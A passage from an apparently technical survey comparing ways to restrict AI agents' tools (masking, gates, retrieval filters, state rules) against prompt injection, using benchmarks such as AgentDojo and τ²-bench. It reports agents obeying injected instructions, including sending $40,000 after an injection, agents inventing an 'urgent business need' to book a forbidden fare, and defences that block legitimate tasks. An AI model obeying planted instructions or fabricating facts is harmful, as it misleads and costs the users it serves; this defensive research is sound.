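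A model's size doesn't determine which variant suits it. Gemma 4 E4B is also small, yet it did better with text than with masking in three of the four domains and equally well in the fourth. Qwen3 8B, about as large as Llama, did better with text in two domains and with masking in the other two. Operators should therefore test whether their model acts on refusals.

Masking didn't make the agents more efficient either. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, they proposed more calls with the token shield than with the prompt shield. On the airline tasks, Llama's average rose from 6.3 calls to 27.9.

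The token shield needs access to the model's token probabilities and separate code for each model's tool-call format. Anand and colleagues used only the prompt shield with two closed models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Success rose in all eight combinations of model and domain, by 3 to 27 percentage points. However, MENTOR doesn't check what an agent writes to people, and its designers consider it unsuitable for tasks that require conversation. The shop could use MENTOR's method for the steps of a refund but not for the chat with the customer.

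### Refusing writes that a tool would accept

Refusing a forbidden call can help an agent complete its task when the tool itself would have accepted the call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the 50 airline tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The airline's cancellation tool runs even when the policy forbids the cancellation. With the older model GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message.

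The researchers added four gates, small functions that read the database and check a proposed change before the tool runs. One checks whether a reservation may be cancelled, one checks baggage changes and one rejects any change to the number of passengers. The fourth requires the agent to have read a record before changing it.

GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Each task had five repetitions, nobody has replicated the result, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gain came from the 18 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call. Success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on those tasks and fell slightly on the other 32. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o mini, whose success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, because 15 new repetitions per task gave almost the same gain.

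The gates differed greatly in accuracy, which these totals don't show. Reddy and colleagues compared the refused calls from pooled runs with the reference solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked calls that belonged to the correct solution. An operator who looked only at the higher overall success rate would have kept the baggage gate.

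In the retail domain, the tools already reject forbidden calls, and gates did not help. With gates, 37 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 40 without them, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected attempts. The shop should therefore first check which of its tools already enforce the policy.

The researchers wrote the gates with the policy at hand and tested them on a single set of tasks, so unfamiliar requests might produce more wrong refusals. The gates also fail open, so a call goes through if its gate crashes. This avoids accidental refusals in a benchmark, but a shop should refuse a refund if the check crashes.

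Part of the improvement may come from the explanation in the refusal rather than the block. Reddy and colleagues didn't test the two separately. In the LeanGuard tests, explaining refusals raised task success by only 2 percentage points, though those tests used different models and rules.

### Injected commands that pass ordinary checks

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* examines refusals in a simulator where an agent repairs failing computer systems while attackers plant instructions in tickets, logs and tool results. The 2,250 runs covered five incidents, four classes of injection and nine versions of the agent.

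Without a gate, 64% of injections succeeded. Checks on policy and argument format reduced this to 4%. The attacks that still succeeded came from injected text in tool results, which can lead to a well-formed call to a permitted tool that passes both checks. The full gate, which also takes injection into account, stopped every attack in the test. It can refuse a call, pass it to a person or rewrite it, for example as a dry run that shows what the call would do.

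The full gate also slowed repairs from 2.4 steps to 4.7, which would prolong the damage in a real outage. The simulator used a programmed stand-in for the language model, which makes the gates easy to compare but doesn't show how a real model would react to refusals. The absence of successful attacks in one simulator also doesn't show that new attacks would fail.

### What a refusal should contain

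A refusal without a permitted next step can leave an agent stuck. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, a user asks for a business-class ticket on a short flight, which the manual forbids without an urgent reason. AgentSpec, another system of runtime rules, refused the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class. Five runs ended without any booking. MENTOR's refusal includes the same booking call with economy class filled in.

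The wording of a refusal can also encourage the agent to make something up. When no shield was active, the booking tool itself rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent business need, and agents often invented one. A refusal should therefore direct the agent to the tool or person that can establish the missing fact.

For the shop, a useful refusal could look like this:

```
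Refused: issue_refund for order 4471. No money was sent.
Reason: a manager has not approved the amount.
Next step: request_approval(order_number=4471)
```

The first line prevents the agent from telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The last line contains a complete call, so the model has less to work out. If the manager has already rejected the refund, the message should say that another attempt won't help, and the next step should be to tell the customer or bring in a person.

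The refusal message should leave out details that would help someone get around the rule. The agent may repeat it to the customer, and a fraudster who reads that only refunds above £50 need approval could ask for two refunds of £49 instead. The message should also not copy free text from the refused call, because an attacker may have written it. The full reason, including the exact limit, can go in a log that neither the model nor the customer can read.

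### Repeated refusals in the logs

The log should record every proposed call, whether or not it ran, with its arguments, the decision, the rule and the task. If the same call is refused for the same reason several times in one task, the agent is usually stuck. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, one task failed in all five runs because the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini. Software can count identical refusals and hand the task to a person after, say, the third.

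A stuck agent may also alternate between several calls. Anand and colleagues show a run in which DynaGuard, a model that judges tool calls, refused 50 calls in a row from Gemma 4. The agent repeated the same three lookups until it reached the call limit. DynaGuard kept requiring the user's confirmation, which the manual didn't call for on lookups, so the agent had no way to meet this requirement. DynaGuard also had no access to the calls it had already refused, and kept producing the same explanation.

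If one rule causes refusals in many unrelated tasks, the operator should suspect the rule first and compare a sample of its refusals with the correct outcomes. If many different rules cause refusals in a single conversation, an injected instruction or a customer probing for limits is more likely, and the operator should examine what the agent read just before the first refusal.

Hiding and masking leave no refusals in the log, because the model never makes the call. If the shop hides issue_refund by mistake, the only sign in the log will be conversations in which customers asked for a refund and didn't get one. The operator therefore has to compare what customers asked for with what the agent did, and record which tools were hidden or masked at each step.

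## Which failures each restriction prevents

Most of the tests described so far examined one restriction at a time. Babu and Iyer compared several ways of choosing an agent's tools on the same tasks, and their RACG paper extended the comparison to risky tools. Other researchers have run similar comparisons on the AgentDojo benchmark, whose creators designed only one of these tool filters, the one built into it.

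### CMTF against longer lists

Babu and Iyer tested CMTF, which shows only the next tool on a shortest path to the goal, against five other methods. They used 100 tools and 102 tasks, divided equally among calendars, email and files. Four models attempted every task with every method, making 2,448 runs. At each step, the model received the request, the established facts and the descriptions of the visible tools, and had to call exactly one tool. A run failed if it hadn't reached the goal after six steps.

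| Visible tools | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tools per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 1.25 | 100 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 10 | 5,039 |
| Every executable tool | 65% | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| Whole path to the goal | 99% | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| Next step only (CMTF) | 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 2,405 |

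Each task has one reference solution, and any call that departs from it counts as wrong, even if it belongs to another valid route.

The averages combine very different results across models. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools visible, so CMTF couldn't raise their success. The improvement came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rose from 48% to 94%, and Nova 2 Pro Preview, which rose from 83% to 100%. For a model that already chooses tools well, the main benefit is lower token use. Claude Sonnet 4 used 24,858 tokens per task with the full list and 1,819 with CMTF.

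Agents that saw the whole path completed as many tasks as agents that saw only the next step, and used only 6% more tokens. The benefit therefore comes mainly from finding the path rather than from hiding its later steps. An operator who wants the agent to have some room to recover from errors could show all the harmless tools on the path with little increase in token use.

When only one tool is visible, the filter has already determined the plan, and the model only fills in the arguments. The 99% result therefore depends heavily on the contracts, which Babu and Iyer wrote along with the tasks and the simulated tool outputs. It shows what the method achieves when every contract is correct, but not how quickly success falls as contracts become incomplete or outdated.

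The keyword lists are also a weak proxy for retrieval because they rank tools by shared words, without the embeddings or rerankers that a real system would probably use. Their results show that a short list without the needed tool can be worse than a long list with it, but they provide little evidence of how CMTF would compare with a well-trained retriever.

### Why fewer tools did worse

Agents completed 65% of tasks when they saw only executable tools and 83% when they saw all 100, even though the shorter list always contained the next tool in the reference solution. Babu and Iyer attribute this to the fact that a tool can be executable without being useful. That doesn't explain the difference, because the full list contains the same useless tools and about 94 others.

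The shorter list lacks only the tools whose required facts are missing. Agents might have reached the goal by calling those tools early, or seeing them might have helped the agents choose among the other tools.

Early calls could have succeeded because the simulated environment returned a prepared output whenever one existed for the task and the tool, apparently without checking the required facts. In the dentist example, a model could complete the task by calling update_event without first looking up the appointment. The benchmark would count this call as wrong and the task as completed. Nova 2 Lite's results fit this pattern. With all tools visible, it completed every task but made 1.10 wrong calls per task.

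The other explanation is that a model needs to see later tools to understand the current step. If the model can't see update_event, it has less reason to search for the appointment's identifier. Babu and Iyer's logs record which tools the model could see and which it chose at every step, so an analysis of early calls could show which explanation is right.

Until then, operators should be cautious about hiding every tool that can't run yet when the software has no path to guide the agent. They could instead leave the later tools visible and have the dispatcher refuse early calls, so the agent can still read the tools' descriptions.

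### Measuring exposure and over-blocking

Task success doesn't show how much harm an agent could have done, so Iyer and Babu measured five other quantities for RACG. In these measurements, a risky tool is one with medium or high risk.

- Attack surface is the average number of risky tools visible at each step.
- Unauthorized exposure counts the visible risky tools whose authorization facts are missing, added up over a task.
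- Injection success is the share of attacks in which the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted.
- Needed-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the agent can see the next tool in the reference solution.
- Over-blocking is the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because the filter never showed a needed tool.

In the illustrative shop, retrieval selects eight tools for a refund. Five are risky, and none of the five is authorized at the first step, so attack surface and unauthorized exposure are both 5 at that step. The state rule leaves only the three low-risk tools visible, which reduces both to 0.

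A filter that hides every tool can score well on the two safety measures. Needed-tool exposure and over-blocking detect this. Such a filter would score a perfect 0 for unauthorized exposure, but its needed-tool exposure would also be 0 and its over-blocking rate would be 100%.

### RACG against the other filters

Iyer and Babu combined the 102 earlier tasks with 80 new ones in which a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorized it. They attacked each new task with three differently worded injections. As the agent in the main test, they reused the always-obedient script from their test of forged authorizations.

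| Visible tools | Tasks completed | Attack surface | Unauthorized exposures per task | Injection success | Needed-tool exposure | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Every executable tool | 100% | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Next step only (CMTF) | 100% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 88% | 0% |
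| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 88% | 50% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 94% | 0% |

Shortening the list of tools may do little to stop injections. The keyword list cut the attack surface by about 90%, but every injection still succeeded because the list included the tool the attacker wanted. An operator should therefore check which risky tools remain as well as how many.

RACG's zeros for unauthorized exposure follow from its definition, because the measure counts exactly the tools that RACG removes. They show only that the software applies the rule correctly. The 100% completion and 0% over-blocking at λ = 2 are more informative, because a strict rule could easily have failed on both.

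A script completed the tasks behind these figures, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often a real model would finish. In the earlier tests, real models that saw every executable tool completed only 65% of the original 102 tasks, while the script completed all of them with the same kind of list. The script also completed every task with the keyword list, even though the needed tool was missing at 18% of the steps.

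A scripted agent that always obeys the attacks is better suited to testing them than a real model. It is the hardest case for the filter because a real model could not make the targeted call more often.

CMTF's 25% injection success rate comes from the 20 tasks with a risky shortcut. Its 0.11 unauthorized exposures per task, across 182 tasks, also total about 20. The 25% therefore does not estimate how often CMTF would fail in a company's own system.

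### The check with seven models

Iyer and Babu repeated the attacks with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model made the risky call in 25% of attacks under CMTF and in none under RACG. All seven completed every task that required an authorization. RACG used 17% more tokens on average because it sometimes added a step to get the authorization.

The test setup offers a simpler explanation for the identical rates than Iyer and Babu's, which is that the protection works across very different models. CMTF shows one tool at a time, and in the shortcut tasks that tool was the risky one. The test also forced the models to call a tool wherever the platform allowed this. A model forced to call a tool would make the risky call even if it ignored the injection completely. The seven-model check therefore confirms that real models work with RACG's lists,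 but it provides little evidence about how easily injections influence them.

Both papers are also limited because the same two people wrote the methods, tasks, contracts and risk labels, along with the attacks in the RACG paper. All tool outputs were simulated. Iyer and Babu say the most important gap in their evidence is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

### AgentDojo's tool filter

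*AgentDojo* (2024) simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. It also tests the tool filter mentioned earlier, in which the model itself uses the user's request to select tools before reading any outside content.

With GPT-4o, this filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. It worked well because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker needed a tool that sends or changes data. But in 17% of the cases, even a perfect filter could not have ruled out the attack, because the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry it out.

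In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 15.3% of attacks got past the filter in banking, but only 2.9% did in the office workspace. Much of the variation between settings is probably due to how often the user and the attacker want the same kind of action. Bank customers, for example, often ask the agent to make a payment, which is also what the attacker wants.

*AgentDojo* also warns that in a session with several tasks, an injection could instruct the agent to wait until the user makes a request that needs the right tool. The benchmark resets the agent after each task, so its results don't cover this. In the shop, a planted instruction could stay in the conversation while the customer asks about opening hours, then take effect when the customer requests a refund. Selecting new tools wouldn't remove the instruction, so the program would have to remove the untrusted text from the context between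 tasks.

### What lists, argument limits and ordering each add

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) used AgentDojo to separate the effects of several restrictions. A model first reads the user's request and the tool catalogue and writes a plan. The plan lists the permitted tools, limits any arguments that the request determines, and states which steps must come first. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan.

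Shavit replayed recorded runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks that were not used to develop the system. The system blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or if the call comes too early. If only the arguments look wrong, it flags the call for review.

| What the software checks | Attack success at the harmful step | Ordinary tasks blocked | Ordinary tasks blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
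| Nothing | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tool list and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tool list, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tool list and arguments, except for reads of the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. AgentDojo's filter did about as well on the same 76 tasks, where attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. Limits on arguments stopped more than half of the attacks that got past the list, including some that used a tool the task needed.

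Checking the order of steps was the least worthwhile addition. It reduced attack success from 4.3% to 2.0%, but nearly doubled the share of blocked tasks. In CMTF, however, the order of steps raised task success. The results probably differ because the orders came from different sources. Babu and Iyer wrote contracts that matched their simulated tools, while Shavit's model predicted an order from the request, and real agents often worked in a different one. An operator should therefore enforce an order only where a tool needs an earlier result or authorization.

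Exempting tools that only read the user's own data halved the number of blocked tasks for the version with a list and argument limits, without letting more attacks reach their harmful step. But when Shavit also exempted get_webpage in the full version, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can leak data by including it in a web address.

The results for argument limits assume that the reviewer rejects every flagged attack, which the earlier evidence on human approvals makes doubtful. Shavit also tried a reasoning model as the reviewer, without showing it any tool outputs. In the version with a list, argument limits and exempt reads, the model allowed 7 of 28 harmless flagged calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. Shavit didn't test attacks written to persuade this reviewer through a call's arguments.

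### The limits of replayed runs

A replay can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. Shavit counts an attack as stopped if the software would have withheld its first harmful call, but the agent might have found another route, so the replay may overstate the protection. The replay also counts every blocked ordinary task as a failure, although an agent might have completed it with other tools.

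In live runs, AgentDojo's agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. Shavit estimates a success rate of about 60% for the version with only a list. The lower figure is weak evidence that Shavit's list is worse, because only AgentDojo's agent could adapt by looking for alternatives.

Shavit attempted a live test with the newer model GPT-5.2. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never obeyed it, so there were no failures for a defence to prevent. Twenty runs are too few to show that the model is safe. If its true failure rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

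Stronger attacks can also succeed against a model that resists fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks without a defence. Attacks that the AutoDojo system generated succeeded more often than the fixed attacks, in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, but 13.9% when the user specified it fully. A filter that selects tools based on the request also has the least information when the user leaves the action open.

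### Live tests of task filters and state rules

Yu and colleagues compared AgentDojo's filter with NOMOS, their system of rules compiled from a written policy, in live runs on the banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B was the agent in both cases.

| Restriction | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 38 of 48 | 64.9% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 11.8% | 28 of 48 | 49.7% |
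| NOMOS | 0% | 34 of 48 | 67.4% |

NOMOS did better because it could permit a payment tool but block payments to unknown recipients, whereas the filter had to allow or withhold the tool for the whole task. The 48 ordinary runs consist of 16 tasks run three times each, so the differences in the middle column are uncertain. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after examining ordinary runs, which may have helped NOMOS.

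Although attack success was 0%, in 8 of 288 attacks the agent responded to the injection by paying somebody the user had paid before. NOMOS allowed this because its policy accepts known recipients, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure because the attacker received nothing. With Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. In one task, the agent sent $40,000 to known recipients in four instalments, although the user had only asked a question.

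The loss of legitimate work varied much more between settings than the protection did.

| Setting | Attack success without NOMOS | With it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The loss was largest on Slack because the rule described earlier blocks any target the user hasn't named, even when the task is to find that target.

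How much AgentDojo's filter reduces task success depends strongly on the model that selects the tools. It caused no reduction with GPT-4o, but a reduction of about 21 percentage points with Gemma 4 26B on banking. *AgentSentry* (2026) tested the filter with three models and found average attack success rates of 5.6%, 7.0% and 0%. The model with 0% completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, so the filter had left it almost unable to work, while the other two models completed 72% and 73%. Operators should therefore test the filter with the model that will select the tools and always report task success alongside attack success.

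The selection can also go wrong if an attacker supplies one of the tools. *Les Dissonances* (2025) found that the filter sometimes removed useful tools, and that misleading descriptions could get malicious tools past it.

### The eight failures and the three restrictions

The table compares an agent under each restriction with an unrestricted agent. "Measured" means at least one test supports the rating, and "argued" means the rating follows from how the restriction works. Every rating assumes the dispatcher refuses calls to tools outside the callable set. A state rule that checks only tool names wouldn't block calls with harmful arguments, and one that runs only when the model receives its tool list wouldn't detect later changes in state.

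| Failure | Fixed removal | Task retrieval | State-conditioned restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong tool from a crowded list | Reduces, measured. GitHub reported gains of 2 to 5 points after cutting 40 tools to 13, but made other changes too | Reduces, argued, if the list contains the right tool. Five keyword matches increased wrong calls from 1.25 to 2.36 per task | Reduces, measured. CMTF cut wrong calls from 1.25 to 0.01 per task. Showing every executable tool increased them to 1.98 |
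| 2. Needed tool missing | Makes worse, measured. Removing one necessary tool in the PRISM example cut success from 93% to 5% | Makes worse, measured. Five keyword matches cut success from 83% to 61% | Makes worse, measured. NOMOS cut success on Slack from 90.5% to 14.3% |
| 3. Right tool used too early | No effect, argued. A tool that stays is available at every step | No effect, measured. Agents made 0.03 premature changes per task with all tools and with five keyword matches | Prevents, measured, if the contracts are correct. The rate under CMTF was 0.00 |
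| 4. Injection triggers a harmful tool | Reduces, measured. PRISM's shorter lists for each role cut harmful actions from 58.2% to 6.1% | Reduces, measured. AgentDojo's filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, with tools chosen before the agent read outside text | Reduces, measured. NOMOS cut attack success on banking from 46.5% to 0%, but allowed some injected payments to known recipients |
| 5. More powerful tool than necessary | Reduces, argued. The operator can remove strong tools that no task needs | No effect, argued. Strong and weak tools for the same job match the request equally well | Reduces, argued. A risk penalty favours a weaker tool if it also leads to the goal |
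| 6. Harmful arguments | Reduces, argued. A narrower credential can refuse payments to other accounts | No effect, argued. Relevance places no limits on arguments | Reduces, measured. Argument limits cut attack success in Shavit's replay from 9.6% to 4.3% |
| 7. Forged authorization | No effect, argued. Tools that need authorization remain for the tasks that use them | No effect, argued. The ranking doesn't depend on authorization | Reduces, measured, if only trusted software can set the facts. RACG's injection success was 0% under this condition and 25% without it |
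| 8. Outdated permission | No effect, argued. Removal doesn't track permissions for the remaining tools | No effect, argued. A relevant tool remains relevant after its permission expires | Reduces, measured, if the dispatcher checks again at execution. Shu's full check stopped all 4,403 invalid calls, but outside systems can still change during a call |

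## Combining the three and testing the result

None of the three restrictions prevents all eight failures, but an operator can use them together and show the model only the tools that pass all three:

visible set = kept inventory ∩ retrieved tools ∩ admissible tools

The symbol ∩ means that only the tools found in every set remain. In the example shop, the operator keeps 40 of 60 tools, retrieval selects 8 of those 40 for a refund request, and the state rule allows 3 of those 8 at the first step.

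When the model makes a call, the dispatcher checks it again:

run the call only if tool ∈ kept inventory ∧ this call is admissible now

This check uses the actual arguments and the current facts, which the software didn't have when it built the list. Repeating the inventory check adds almost no overhead and blocks calls to any tool that a server has added since the operator's last review.

### Calls to tools outside the retrieved set

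The dispatcher's rule doesn't consider whether retrieval selected the tool. Suppose the shop's agent is answering a question about opening hours and calls find_order, an admissible tool that retrieval didn't select. Running the call wouldn't violate any policy, and if retrieval ranked the tools wrongly, refusing the call could make the task fail.

There is still good reason to refuse the call, because the model hasn't received the tool's parameter schema and has to guess the arguments. It may also have picked up the tool's name from planted text. AgentDojo's filter stops many injections because it selects tools before the agent reads outside content. The dispatcher removes that protection if it also runs tools the filter left out.

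The shop can treat such a call as a search. The dispatcher doesn't run it, but the software adds the tool's description if the loading rules allow that. The model can then see the schema and call the tool, so a ranking mistake adds one extra request.

### Adding the prerequisites of each retrieved tool

Layers that each work correctly can still block a task when combined. Suppose the shop retrieves only five tools for the refund of the broken kettle. In the earlier ranking, the top five include issue_refund but not verify_customer, which ranked eighth. The state rule withholds issue_refund until the shop has verified the customer, but the agent has no tool to verify the customer. The operator might then look for the fault in the wrong layer, because the log would show the state rule correctly withholding a payment.

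If each of three layers independently withholds a needed tool in 3% of tasks, about 9% of tasks fail.

The remedy is to add the prerequisites of every retrieved tool, using the tool contracts.

1. Start with the tools that retrieval selected.
2. For each tool, list the required facts and authorization facts that the state doesn't contain.
3. For each missing fact, add a tool from the kept inventory that can produce it. If several can, take the trusted tool with the lowest risk.
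4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the added tools until there is nothing left to add.

For issue_refund, this adds find_order, verify_customer, check_refund_policy and request_approval. Step 2 has to include the authorization facts, because if the software followed only the required facts, it would add only find_order and the refund would remain blocked.

If retrieval finds each tool with probability 0.95, it finds all five tools for the refund with probability of about 0.77. With the prerequisites added, retrieval only has to find issue_refund, so the probability rises to 0.95. This assumes the contracts are correct, but an occasional missing link does little harm. If one prerequisite link in 50 is missing, the chance that a given prerequisite has no link and is also missed by retrieval is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

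In *LIBRA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how low prerequisite tools can rank. For a request to change a phone alarm, an embedding retriever ranked the tool that updates alarms first and the login tool 28th. In a chemistry task, the tool needed to convert the input format ranked 169th.

LIBRA learns such links before any user request arrives. A model proposes ways to call each tool, and LIBRA tries pairs of tools in a sandbox. It passes the output of one tool to another, then repeats the second call from the same saved state with an unrelated value. If the call works only with the first tool's output, LIBRA records the first tool as a prerequisite for the second. For tools that depend on a state, such as being logged in, it makes the same call before and after the other tool runs.

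Following these links one step back raised recall by an average of 7.9 percentage points across three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps whose tasks need about eight tools each. Recall among the first 15 tools rose there from 28.7% to 40.7%, so most of the required tools were still missing. LIBRA keeps the list at a fixed length, so a prerequisite that moves onto it pushes another tool off. Li and colleagues measured only these lists, not how many tasks an agent completed with them.

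LIBRA's sandbox test would probably miss the shop's most important prerequisites. If the payment tool issues a refund whether or not a manager has approved it, the test won't detect that approval is required. The operator therefore has to write the authorization facts by hand.

Adding every prerequisite can also make the list long again. *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion* (2025), an earlier method of this kind, uses a collection of 573 tools with an average of 6.3 dependencies each. Five retrieved tools could bring in about 30 more, although many share helpers such as get_current_time. Step 2 limits this growth by skipping facts the state already contains.

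The operator can find conflicts before deployment by running the same procedure on every tool in the kept inventory. If it finds a missing fact that none of these tools produces, fixed removal has probably taken out a tool that the state rule depends on.

### Which layer runs first

The order of the layers matters, unlike in a plain intersection, because retrieval returns a fixed number of tools from whatever list it receives.

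If the shop applies the state rule before retrieval, the software ranks only admissible tools. At the first step, the rule removes issue_refund and the four other inadmissible tools, so verify_customer moves from eighth place to third and appears in a list of five. But the software has to search again whenever a fact changes, and it can't look up the prerequisites of issue_refund once that tool is gone. A prerequisite that has little in common with the request could still rank low among the admissible tools.

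If the shop applies the state rule after retrieval, it searches once, adds the prerequisites, and then reveals tools as the agent establishes facts. But some places on the list may go to tools this user will never be allowed to use, such as one reserved for staff.

The shop can avoid both problems by checking permissions in two stages. It checks those that stay the same throughout a task, such as the user's role, before retrieval, and those that depend on facts the task establishes, such as amount_approved, after retrieval. The full order is inventory, user's permissions, retrieval, prerequisites, state rule and dispatcher. The prerequisite step may add only tools that passed the first two checks.

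Each fact must also keep its meaning as it passes between layers. Zheng and Yang found that controls that work separately can fail together when a fact is lost or changes meaning between them. In all their normal scenarios, one component replaces the short name of a destination with its actual address. In the shop, a manager might approve a refund to "the customer's card", and a later component might look up the card number. An attacker who changes the stored card between these two steps would receive the money, even though each component worked correctly. The approval should therefore contain the card number itself, or an identifier that always refers to the same card.

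### Asking for a missing tool

An agent that lacks a tool needs a way to ask for one, as in the BRIA method, and a request should change only the retrieved set. The software searches the tools this user is allowed to use, then adds the matches and their prerequisites. The state rule stays the same, so an agent that repeatedly asks for issue_refund still can't call it without amount_approved. If the search finds nothing, the software can report the missing tool to the operator, who decides whether to install one.

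Google Cloud describes a stricter rule for agents that load skills, which are packages of tools and instructions. Before the agent loads a skill, a policy system checks the request against constraints an administrator wrote in ordinary language. In Google's example, the system refuses to load any skill that can send messages or write to external systems if the conversation already contains text from an email, web page or uploaded document.

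The documentation gives no test results. The example controls only loading, so a skill the agent loaded before reading the untrusted text would remain available unless the dispatcher applied the same rule to each call. A shop whose customers write by email couldn't use the rule as it stands, because the customer's first message would prevent the refund tool from loading.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can request more within limits its owner sets in advance. Each grant is a lease that expires. A ceiling forbids certain combinations in one session, such as untrusted input together with sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. These properties stay attached to the session after a lease ends, because what the agent read is still in its context.

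The agent pays for extra authority from a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = 1 / (1 − φ) × sum of (power × repetition factor)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The software always refuses a request that would add the third. In the example settings, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The repetition factor rises with each recent request, including refused ones.

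Parkinson and colleagues simulated a coding agent that follows an injected instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requested access to one private repository a minute, and its budget use rose from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gained access to eight repositories, didn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and lost access to all eight when the budget ran out. The software combined the agent's other 22 requests into one question to the owner. The ceiling blocked every attempt to write to a public repository, even after the agent had lost access to the private ones. The ceiling therefore prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long.

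The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the idea, so the simulation provides little evidence of how real agents would behave. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. In the shop, every refund conversation combines a stranger's text, customer data and a payment, so the ceiling would forbid all refunds unless the owner made an exception for each one, which could take the form of a manager's approval. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the question put to an owner on the software's own records rather than on the agent's explanation, which an injected instruction may have shaped.

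### Combinations of individually permitted tools

The combined rule judges each tool separately, but two permitted tools can cause harm together, as when an agent reads an internal document with one and sends it out with the other. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems of agent authorization.

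Schneider and colleagues built the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which checks the whole set of tools before a session starts. Each tool's policy lists the highest sensitivity of the data the tool handles, whether that data must stay inside the organization, whether the tool sends data out, which parts of the network it may run in, and how long a session may last. The Compositor combines the policies by taking the strictest value for each item. It rejects the set if, for example, one tool handles confidential data and another sends data outside.

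Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so a reviewer can concentrate on what the new tool changes. But checking tools in pairs isn't enough. If one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone but no zone is open to all three.

The researchers tested every combination of 16 policies that cover 32 tools. In the default mode, where every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, the Compositor rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a second mode, which drops the clearance requirement but still stops sensitive data from reaching tools that send it out, it rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures depend on how the researchers wrote the policies and don't measure how many useful tasks would fail.

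Over-blocking could be severe. The email policy was incompatible with each of the other 15 policies in both modes, so an assistant that reads an internal wiki and emails a summary to a colleague couldn't start. Schneider and colleagues argue that an organization can recover from too much restriction, for example by dividing the work into shorter chains, but not from a leak.

The Compositor also tracks the data the agent reads. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and then employee salaries. When it tries to upload a file to a cloud service, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. The researchers demonstrated this in only three scenarios.

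The shop's agent has to both read customer records and write to customers, so tracking actual data is more practical than rejecting combinations at the start. Once the agent has read a record, the state rule can limit send_message to the contact address on that order. The contracts described earlier only list facts that must be present, so the shop would have to add a restriction that applies when a fact is present.

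### AgenTRIM

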